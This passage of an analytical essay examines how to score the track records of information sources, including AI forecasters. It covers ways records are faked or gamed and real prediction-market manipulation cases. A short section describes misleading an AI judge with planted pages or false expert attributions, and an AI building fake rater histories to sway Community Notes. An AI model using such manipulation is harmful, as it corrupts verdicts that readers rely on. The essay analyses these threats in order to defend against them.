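2. Sample specific claims, date them, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises.
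3. Have a language model check whether the factual claims match primary sources, the predictions came true and the promises were kept on time.
4. Combine the results into a rating for each type of claim, and let readers look through the individual judgments and change the method.

A browser tool could then warn readers about a source with a bad record, perhaps only on some subjects.

Forethought estimates that checking a claim could use thousands of tokens, the pieces of text that AI companies charge for, and that a meaningful record would need hundreds to tens of thousands of claims. By its estimate, this would cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars for each person whose record is checked. Hundreds of dollars is a lot for one reader but little for a record that thousands of people use. A few hundred claims would be enough to tell 60 percent accuracy from 50 percent, if they resemble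 the claims that readers care about.

Forethought suggests handling vague claims by averaging over their plausible meanings. On controversial subjects, readers could choose which sources to trust as a check, or the tool could mark the claim as disputed. People might play safe with boring claims or delete old mistakes, so the tool would also track who says interesting things and who deletes their mistakes. The social problems may be harder. Most people may not care enough to use the tool, unreliable sources would have reason to attack it or set up rivals, and someone with a bad rating might sue. Forethought mostly relies on an open method that anyone can inspect to deal with attacks, rivals and lawsuits.

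Letting readers choose the trusted sources could bring back the problem with ratings. Two readers who chose different sources would see different track records for the same person, and each might find that the people they already agreed with were reliable.

A small prototype suggests that a language model can help extract and score predictions. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had OpenAI's o1 extract predictions about technology from a newspaper article by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. The model found 10 of the 14 predictions that human researchers had found. It gave seven of those 10 the same score as the humans did, on a scale of 2 for right, 1 for ambiguous and 0 for wrong. The total number of predictions it extracted varied from 12 to 17 between runs.

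This result comes from one article and an old model, and newer models would probably do better. But collecting the texts may be harder than scoring them. It took five of the human project's roughly eight person-weeks, and Spicer didn't try to automate that step. He also argues that Brier scores don't suit predictions like Asimov's, which come without probabilities.

### AI forecasters against human experts

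Some AI systems state probabilities, and public tournaments score them on the same questions as human forecasters. At Metaculus, a forecasting platform, a team of the ten best AI systems competes each season against ten professional forecasters. The table gives the AI team's score, where 0 means a tie and a negative number means the professionals did better.

| Season | AI team's score against professionals |
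|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.94). Professionals still took the top four individual places and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August in the separate Summer Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter.

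The Metaculus results also support choosing sources by record. A team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08, much worse than the ten best. Some of that difference may come from choosing the ten best in hindsight, since systems finish at the top of any one season partly through luck.

ForecastBench also shows a near tie. In Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the comparison relies on the difficulty adjustment. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams do better than individuals. The institute planned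 a new human round for autumn 2026.

A more basic problem is that forecasters can copy the market price, which ForecastBench shows them. Good Judgment points out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus calculated that submitting the price unchanged would score 70.9 on the index, matching or beating 75 percent of the leaderboard. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the price they saw, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

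A source can build a good track record by copying a better source, but then its verdict adds no information to the original. ForecastBench addresses this by scoring forecasters relative to the market, so copying the market earns no credit. A site that scored heating advice could likewise score each source relative to the standard official estimate.

### Sources without a record

Weighting by track record can itself produce cumulative advantage. Readers ask a source with a good record more questions, so more of its claims are settled and its score becomes more certain. A new source's score stays at the average because nobody consults that source.

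With the shrinkage above, a source with 80 right answers out of 100 has an estimated accuracy of 76 percent, and a newcomer has an estimated accuracy of 60 percent. An AI search system that always used the source with the best estimate would never pick the newcomer, even if the newcomer were right 90 percent of the time. The leader's record reflects its accuracy, unlike early luck in the music market, but the leader stays ahead because the system never tests the alternatives.

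X's rules for AI writers partly work this way. Doubling the hit rate raises the daily limit tenfold. Writers with good records can also see more posts, and see them sooner. Half the posts in the largest feed were less than about three hours old, compared with ten hours in the small feed open to new writers. But a higher share of posts in the small feed deserve a note, and notes by X's own AI writer succeeded equally often in both feeds.

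The usual remedy is to reserve some exposure for untested sources. This means choosing between using the option that looks best so far and learning about others. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines called one-armed bandits.

Testing new sources can mean more wrong answers for the readers who get them. Suppose the established source is right 80 percent of the time and ten newcomers arrive, nine of them right 55 percent of the time and one 90 percent. If the system gives each newcomer 100 questions, readers get 215 more wrong answers than the established source would have given them. If it then switches to the best newcomer, readers get one fewer wrong answer per ten questions, so it takes 2,150 more questions to make up for the extra errors.

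The system can reduce the number of extra wrong answers by dropping weak newcomers early. If it drops any newcomer that gets fewer than 14 of its first 20 answers right, it will drop a source that is right 55 percent of the time in 87 percent of cases, and almost never drop one that is right 90 percent of the time. The expected number of extra wrong answers falls from 215 to about 60. The system could also save untested sources for questions where a mistake does little harm and users quickly find out whether the answer was right, such as how to reset a boiler.

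All this assumes that some newcomers are better than the established source. If none are, the exposure given to them is wasted. And if names are easy to create, a bad source can return under a new name and get another share each time, so the reserved exposure should go to each verified person or company rather than to each name.

Some newcomers can build a record without any readers. Anyone can submit forecasts to ForecastBench, which publishes preliminary results after at least 225 questions have settled, typically about ten days later. Nobody has to rely on the forecasts in the meantime. An AI search system could ask new sources for forecasts, score them when the outcomes are known, and only then show the sources to readers. This would work for the engineer's 200 houses but not for Community Notes, where the score comes from readers and every test takes up some of their attention.

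Even with a good newcomer policy, people may defer too much. *Tracking expert influential predictions about AI*, a proposal for a website of experts' records, mentions the risk of "deference cascades", in which people change their views based on one another's reputations and stop examining the question. As with ratings, one defence is to collect all the forecasts before showing any of them.

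## How can a track record be gamed?

Once a good record brings readers or money, people who can't forecast have a reason to manufacture one. Suppose a would-be adviser opens 1,024 accounts and has them predict ten events, each as likely to happen as not. On the first event, half the accounts predict yes and half predict no. The adviser drops the 512 that were wrong and splits the rest the same way on the next event. After ten events, exactly one account is left, and all its predictions were right. A reader who sees only that account will think luck had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing its record.

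The scheme takes 2,046 posts, which would take a person 170 hours at five minutes each. Forethought estimates that a good language model can assess a tweet and draft a note about it for 1 to 10 cents. At that price, all the posts would cost between $20 and $205.

If we know how many accounts there were, we can correct for their number. A run that one guessing account produces with probability p appears in at least one of N accounts with probability at most N × p. To keep the risk of being fooled below 5 percent, we need a record with p below 0.05/N. For a single account, five correct coin-flip calls in a row are enough. For 1,024 accounts we need 15 in a row, and for a million accounts 25. The required record grows slowly because each extra call doubles the number of accounts a faker needs.

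The failed accounts have disappeared, so nobody knows how many accounts there were to begin with. Suppose a real expert is right 90 percent of the time, and so gets ten out of ten in 35 percent of attempts. If one account in ten belongs to an expert and the rest guess, with a 50 percent chance of being right each time, experts hold 97.5 percent of the perfect records. If cheap AI-run accounts lower the share of experts to one in ten thousand, experts hold only 3.4 percent of the perfect records, although the records look the same in both cases.

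A platform can help by verifying who is behind each account and counting every account that person ever opened. More simply, readers can ignore everything an account did before they noticed it and score only its later calls, because an account that survived by luck will get about five of its next ten right.

Some people invent a track record without making real predictions. Ars Technica's *Polymarket's viral videos showed people winning big, but the bets were fake* (2026) describes a Wall Street Journal investigation into Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets. The company had paid dozens of social media users to film themselves placing bets on near-perfect copies of its website. A video or screenshot of past success is therefore no evidence, so a record should come from whoever settled the claims.

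### Choosing what to be scored on

A source can look more skilled than it is by answering easy questions. Suppose source A forecasts savings only for houses with old electric heaters, where 95 percent of owners save money, and gives every house a 95 percent chance of saving. Source B forecasts for houses with gas boilers, where half of owners save, and correctly sorts them into two equal groups, one with an 80 percent chance of saving and the other with a 20 percent chance.

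| Average Brier score (lower is better) | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| The source | 0.0475 | 0.16 |
| Someone who knows only what share of these houses save | 0.0475 | 0.25 |
| Improvement | 0 | 0.09 |

Source A has a much better score but provides only information that anyone could look up. X's hit rate for AI note writers has a similar weakness, since a writer that covers only obviously fake pictures will probably score higher than one that covers disputed statistics.

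Scoring everyone on the same questions removes this advantage. The q(1 − q) term in the expected Brier score given earlier depends only on the question, so it cancels when we compare two sources that answered the same one. The difference between their expected scores then depends only on how far each forecast was from the true chance. The sources must also answer at the same time, because someone who forecasts the year's heating bill in November has already seen most of it. If sources can skip questions, they can again gain by choosing which ones to answer, unless the scorer fills each gap with a standard benchmark forecast.

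Vague wording is harder to deal with, because a prediction like "Heat pumps will struggle this winter" can pass as right in almost any winter. Prediction markets show how far careful wording helps, since people bet money on written rules. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 185,550 Polymarket questions and 1,549 official clarifications of their rules, or about one for every 120 questions. Traders disputed 0.9 percent of requests for an outcome. Written rules therefore settle most questions without trouble, but the exceptions can involve a lot of money. According to *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026), $345 million depended on whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran counted as a "permanent" end to hostilities.

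Finally, a source can delete its mistakes. If it makes 100 coin-flip claims and later removes 40 of the 50 wrong ones, 50 of the remaining 60, or 83 percent, are right. Deleting isn't always dishonest. X's own AI note writer deletes notes that look likely to fail, which saves raters time, but a record that left those notes out would overstate its success rate. Somebody else can guard against this by keeping dated copies of every claim and counting deleted claims as wrong.

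Some forecasters publish a claim in encrypted form, so they can keep it secret at first and later prove they made it in advance. This only works if they have to reveal every claim. Otherwise they can encrypt both a yes and a no, and reveal only the one that turns out to be right.

### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

As described earlier, a source that gives every house the average chance of saving money is perfectly calibrated, and that average is all it needs to know. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even the average.

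They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who picks the weather and wants the forecaster to look bad. The usual calibration score after t days is

K = (1/t) Σₛ (cₛ − ā(cₛ))²

where cₛ is the forecast on day s and ā(cₛ) is the share of rainy days among all days with that same forecast. A perfectly calibrated forecaster has K = 0.

If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can always keep K at 0.25 or higher by making it dry whenever the forecast is 50 percent or more and making it rain otherwise. Every forecast is then at least 50 percentage points away from the actual frequency of rain on the days she gave it. But if she picks her forecast partly at random, and the opponent has to choose the weather before seeing the pick, she can bring K close to zero in the long run whatever the opponent does.

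One simple method uses only her past errors. Suppose she limits herself to forecasts of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 percent, and keeps a tally for each. It has rained on more than 30 percent of the days when she forecast 30, and on fewer than 40 percent of the days when she forecast 40. Today she picks one of those two forecasts at random. Rain would improve the tally for 40 if she picked 40, but worsen the tally for 30 if she picked 30. A dry day would do the reverse. If she sets the odds between the two forecasts correctly, the expected improvement and the expected harm nearly cancel whether or not it rains. She can always find either a pair like this or a forecast whose tally is already right, because it can't rain on fewer than 0 percent or more than 100 percent of days. By using finer steps, she can bring K as close to zero as she likes.

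Companies can easily advertise calibration. One might announce that when its chatbot is 80 percent sure, it is right 80 percent of the time, but a system that knows almost nothing could pass that test. Ranking forecasters by calibration can also put them in the wrong order.

| Forecast | Calibration score K | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent every day | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 percent before dry days, 90 percent before wet ones | 0.01 | 0.01 |
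| 0 percent before dry days, 100 percent before wet ones | 0 | 0 |

The first forecaster is better calibrated than the second, but nobody deciding whether to carry an umbrella would choose her.

Mathematicians have since extended Foster and Vohra's result to many other tests of a single forecaster. Comparing forecasters on the same questions is much harder to game. Under the Brier score, a source that knows the true chances beats any rival, on average, by the mean squared distance between the rival's forecasts and those chances. Someone who always forecasts the average therefore loses to someone who can tell the cases apart. But the comparison must include at least one informed forecast, such as a market price. If every forecaster is ignorant, the winner is the luckiest or the least overconfident.

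### Prizes for first place

The Brier score rewards honesty if a source cares about its average score, but many sources care about coming first. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models a forecaster who wants to beat a rival, and finds that she should usually report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one she believes.

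*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how a forecaster can improve her chance of winning by exaggerating. She believes an event has an 80 percent chance, and her rival believes it has a 90 percent chance. If both report honestly, she gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20 percent chance. If she says 95 percent instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80 percent chance. Her expected Brier score gets only slightly worse, from 0.16 to 0.1825.

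Andrew Landgraf reasoned this way when he won a 2017 contest on the machine learning site Kaggle to predict the results of an American college basketball tournament. He told Kaggle that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Titles can have the same effect as prizes. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) mentions that forecasters could earn the name "Superforecaster" by finishing in the top 2 percent on one website with more than 100 predictions, which is a different aim from being as accurate as possible. The distortion is largest when there are few questions, and the accuracy records described earlier were mostly very short.

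Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without an element of chance can make honesty strictly the best policy. Their solution is a lottery, in which each of n forecasters wins with probability

1/n + (1/n)(Rᵢ − average R of the others)

where R is 1 minus the Brier score. In the example, the first forecaster then expects to win 50.5 percent of the time if she says 80 percent and 49.4 percent of the time if she says 95, so exaggeration no longer pays.

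But luck decides most of the result. To reduce the role of luck, Witkowski and colleagues run a separate lottery for every question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, the most accurate forecaster almost always wins, provided that the questions are unrelated to one another. The number of questions needed can be large. In the earlier heating example, the source that sorted houses into two groups scored 0.04 Brier points per question better than the one that gave every house 75 percent. It would win 52 percent of the lotteries, and so take the prize about two times in three after 100 questions and nine times in ten after 1,000. If both sources reported honestly, adding up their scores would pick the better one more than 99 times in 100 after 100 questions.

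A reader or search system can weight sources without holding a contest, by giving each one credit based on its own score, so that a source that finishes second loses little credit. Sources still have some incentive to exaggerate. Under the multiplicative-weights rule with η = 0.5, a source that believes an event has an 80 percent chance maximizes its expected weight after one question by reporting about 85 percent. Smaller values of η bring the best report closer to what the source believes, but also make the weights slower to learn.

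### Building a record in order to spend it

An account can also be accurate for years because its owner wants people to believe it once. The sum is the same as for the dishonest eBay dealer described earlier, except that the owner may be able to build a new record under another name. Let G be the gain from one lie, q the chance that it ruins the record, V what the record would otherwise earn, and C the cost of a new one. The owner loses no more than the smaller of V and C, so the lie pays when

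G > q × min(V, C)

Suppose a heating website can expect to earn £20,000 over the coming years because people trust it, and a manufacturer offers its owner £3,000 to publish one false savings figure. If the lie has a 50% chance of being exposed and the record can't be replaced, the expected loss is £10,000, so the owner should refuse. If AI can build a replacement record for £200, the expected loss is at most £100. The website's reputation is still worth £20,000, but it no longer deters the owner from lying. Someone who builds a record only to lie needs the gain from the lie (G) to exceed the cost of building the record (C), and AI makes that easier too by lowering C.

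A single lie barely changes an ordinary accuracy score. A source with 500 right answers and one wrong one is still right 99.8 percent of the time. Multiplicative weights are also slow to react when a source with a large lead starts giving wrong answers. If one source has an average Brier score of 0.01 over 100 questions and its rival has 0.16, then with η = 0.5 the first ends up with about 1,800 times the weight of the second. It could then be completely wrong on 17 questions in a row and still have more weight than its rival, even if the rival kept averaging 0.16. The algorithm's guarantee limits only the total loss over all questions, so it doesn't protect a reader for whom one question mattered far more than the rest.

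Topic-specific records make the trick harder. The easiest way to collect 500 right answers is to pick easy questions, such as the capitals of countries, but right answers to those aren't evidence that a source knows about heat pumps. If readers count only claims about heating costs, the faker has to know about heating costs.

Weighting answers by their stakes helps in a similar way. If each of the 500 right answers was worth about £10 to readers, and the lie led 50 of them to spend £8,000 each on the wrong system, the source was right on £5,000 out of £405,000, or 1.2 percent. That score comes too late to help those 50 readers, but they could have applied the same idea in advance by trusting a source with an £8,000 decision only if it had been right about decisions of that size before. This doesn't stop a source that has been right about large decisions from later misleading readers for profit.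 Readers' only protection against that is the owner's fear of losing a valuable track record.

### Attacking the judge

Prediction markets provide the best evidence of attacks on the judge, because money depends on each verdict and much of the betting is public. Several recent cases involve Polymarket.

In April 2026 a trader bet $119 that the temperature in Paris would go above about 18°C on a particular day, and made $21,398 when a sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport recorded a sudden spike. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that no other station nearby recorded the spike, and that local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. The French weather service complained to the police about possible tampering, and people online suspect someone used a lighter or a hairdryer. The trader deleted the account, but an archived copy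 of the bets survives. Polymarket switched to a sensor at another airport, which could also be tampered with. Requiring similar readings from several sensors would be a better defence.

The previous November, a map of the war in Ukraine briefly showed a Russian advance into the town of Myrnohrad, just as a bet on the town's capture was due to settle. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that the advance vanished from the map after the bet had paid out. The Institute for the Study of War, which makes the map, called it an "unauthorized and unapproved edit". According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, traders had put $1.3 million into that market, and the institute then took one researcher's name off the map's credits. The institute had spent years building its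 reputation with readers other than bettors, and says it never agreed to judge bets. Whoever made the edit was exploiting the institute's reputation rather than their own, so the risk of damaging it would not have been much of a deterrent.

Journalists can settle bets without knowing it. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh. People had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and intercepted missiles didn't count. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (2026) describes emails asking Fabian to call it an interception, a forged screenshot in which he seemed to agree, an offer to share winnings with a colleague if the colleague could persuade him, and then death threats. One man wrote that Fabian would cost his group $900,000.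 Fabian did not change the report, and Polymarket banned the accounts involved. He worries that other journalists might accept the money.

Polymarket uses a system called UMA to settle disputed outcomes. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit, and the outcome stands unless somebody challenges it. Repeated challenges send it to a vote among holders of UMA's digital tokens, with more tokens giving more votes. In March 2025, a market with about $7 million in trades asked whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. No deal had been agreed, but a large token holder cast enough votes to settle it as yes, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

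The voters often have an interest in the result. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis in which at least one voter had money on the outcome in about one dispute in five. The ten largest token holders had more than half the votes in most disputes. In The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denies manipulation in another disputed market, about whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit. A financial interest doesn't prove a dishonest vote, and a wrong verdict can come from an honest misreading of the rules.

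UMA's penalties don't necessarily help. Token holders who vote with the minority lose money, according to DL News. A voter who is certain the answer is no but expects the majority to vote yes then has a reason to vote yes. Community Notes raters face a similar temptation, because their records also measure agreement with a verdict.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, propose a rule that the stake dishonest voters would lose must be at least as large as what they could gain by corrupting the market. Anyone who thinks a vote was wrong can pay a deposit to send it to a more trusted reviewer, who can take the stake of those who voted wrongly. In simulations on past Polymarket data, getting enough voters to take part required extra rewards of about $120 or less for 99 percent of the markets that met the rule, under the middle assumption about costs. The scheme's weakness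 is that everybody has to trust the final reviewer.

### Making the forecast come true

Some traders seem to have changed the outcome they were betting on. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that paid $1 if Bitcoin's price was higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) found that after the launch, net buying or selling on the largest Bitcoin exchange rose by about 50 percent in the last ten seconds of each window, and that prices partly moved back soon afterwards.

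Dai and colleagues picked out the tenth of windows with the most unusual final burst. In these windows, a side with a 90 to 100 percent chance just before the close lost 34 percent of the time when the burst went against it, compared with 1 percent in normal windows. Just 821 of the roughly 243,000 accounts made $8.2 million in the suspicious windows and about nothing in the others. The researchers identified these traders from their profits, so they can't prove what any individual intended. But traders who were only insuring themselves against losses would have had little reason to trade when the outcome was nearly certain.

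Polymarket sharply reduced this manipulation in August 2026 by starting to settle the contract on an average price, soon taken over the final 60 seconds, so that a ten-second push moved the result only a sixth as much. The same detection method identifies 921 accounts that made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change. Those accounts made $8,000 in the next 79 days. A popular financial commentator could make a forecast come true in much the same way by telling followers to buy. Scoring forecasts of things the source can't influence, or averaging the outcome over a longer period, would limit this.

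### Fooling an AI judge or a crowd of raters

Scoring thousands of ordinary claims will probably need AI judges. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) suggests that language models could interpret the rules and settle routine questions, leaving ambiguous ones to people. Such a judge would probably be cheaper to mislead than a token vote. One article on a personal website put a false claim into AI answers about hot dogs, and in the tests described earlier, a sentence attributing a wrong answer to an expert often changed a model's verdict. A source could try to mislead the judge by publishing a page that confirms its own forecast.

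People could make a track record harder to game by deciding, when a source makes a claim, which evidence will settle it, such as particular meters or official statistics, and by hiding the source's name from the judge. They could also check a random sample of verdicts. If they check one in twenty, a source that corrupts a verdict has a 5 percent chance of getting caught, so the penalty must be at least 20 times the possible gain to deter it.

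The Community Notes rating equation gives an idea of how many accounts an attack would take. With the average rating of 0.3 from the earlier example, if six accounts on each side of politics rate a new note as helpful and nobody else rates it, the note scores 0.7 before shrinkage and 0.40 after, which is just enough to publish it. Hiding a good note can take even fewer accounts. Note B in that example, which 40 raters had brought to 0.41, would fall to 0.38 after one "not helpful" rating from each side.

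The accounts would first need rating histories that place some on the left and others on the right, and that match at least two-thirds of past verdicts. An AI that can predict which notes will succeed could build those histories with little effort, then use the accounts to rate the one note that matters. This scenario comes from a simplified calculation, not a recorded attack, and X's other checks would probably stop some attempts. Even so, past agreement with others is weak protection against a rater who agreed only to build a good record.

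### What a fake record costs

The table compares the price of faking a track record with the price of faking polish or popularity. It assumes that each post costs 1 cent, the low end of Forethought's estimate, and that a fake vote costs the same. In the last three rows, the scorer chooses questions that are coin flips, and the faker drops each account as soon as it can no longer succeed.

| What the faker wants | What it takes | Cost |
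|---|---|---|
| A polished post | 1 post | 1 cent |
| A false lead of 100 votes | 100 votes | $1 |
| 80 percent right, with free choice of claims and deletion | about 100 posts | $1 |
| 10 right out of 10 on set questions | 2,046 posts | $20 |
| 20 right out of 20 on set questions | 2.1 million posts | $21,000 |
| 80 right out of 100 on set questions | about 75 billion posts | $750 million |

A record is no harder to fake than popularity if the source decides what goes into it. If the source must answer set questions and can't delete posts, an expert who is right 80 percent of the time can earn the last record above with 100 posts, for about $1, while a guesser would need hundreds of millions of dollars. Spence required this kind of cost difference for a signal to be informative, and polish no longer provides it. Sites that verify accounts, or accept ratings only from paying customers, make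 votes more expensive, but the cost of a false lead still rises only in proportion to its size.

Fake popularity also lasts longer than a fake track record. A false lead in votes can attract real votes, so the faker may only have to create it once. The account that got ten coin flips right will get about half of the next 20 right, which brings its record down to about 20 out of 30. If readers ignore old records, it also has to keep answering.

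People who can't afford to fake a long record on set questions can still try to buy a real one from its owner or influence the source used to judge the answers. Influencing a sensor, a map or a reporter may cost far less than the amount in the last row of the table, so designers of a scoring system with good rules for accounts and questions should put most of their remaining effort into protecting its verdicts.
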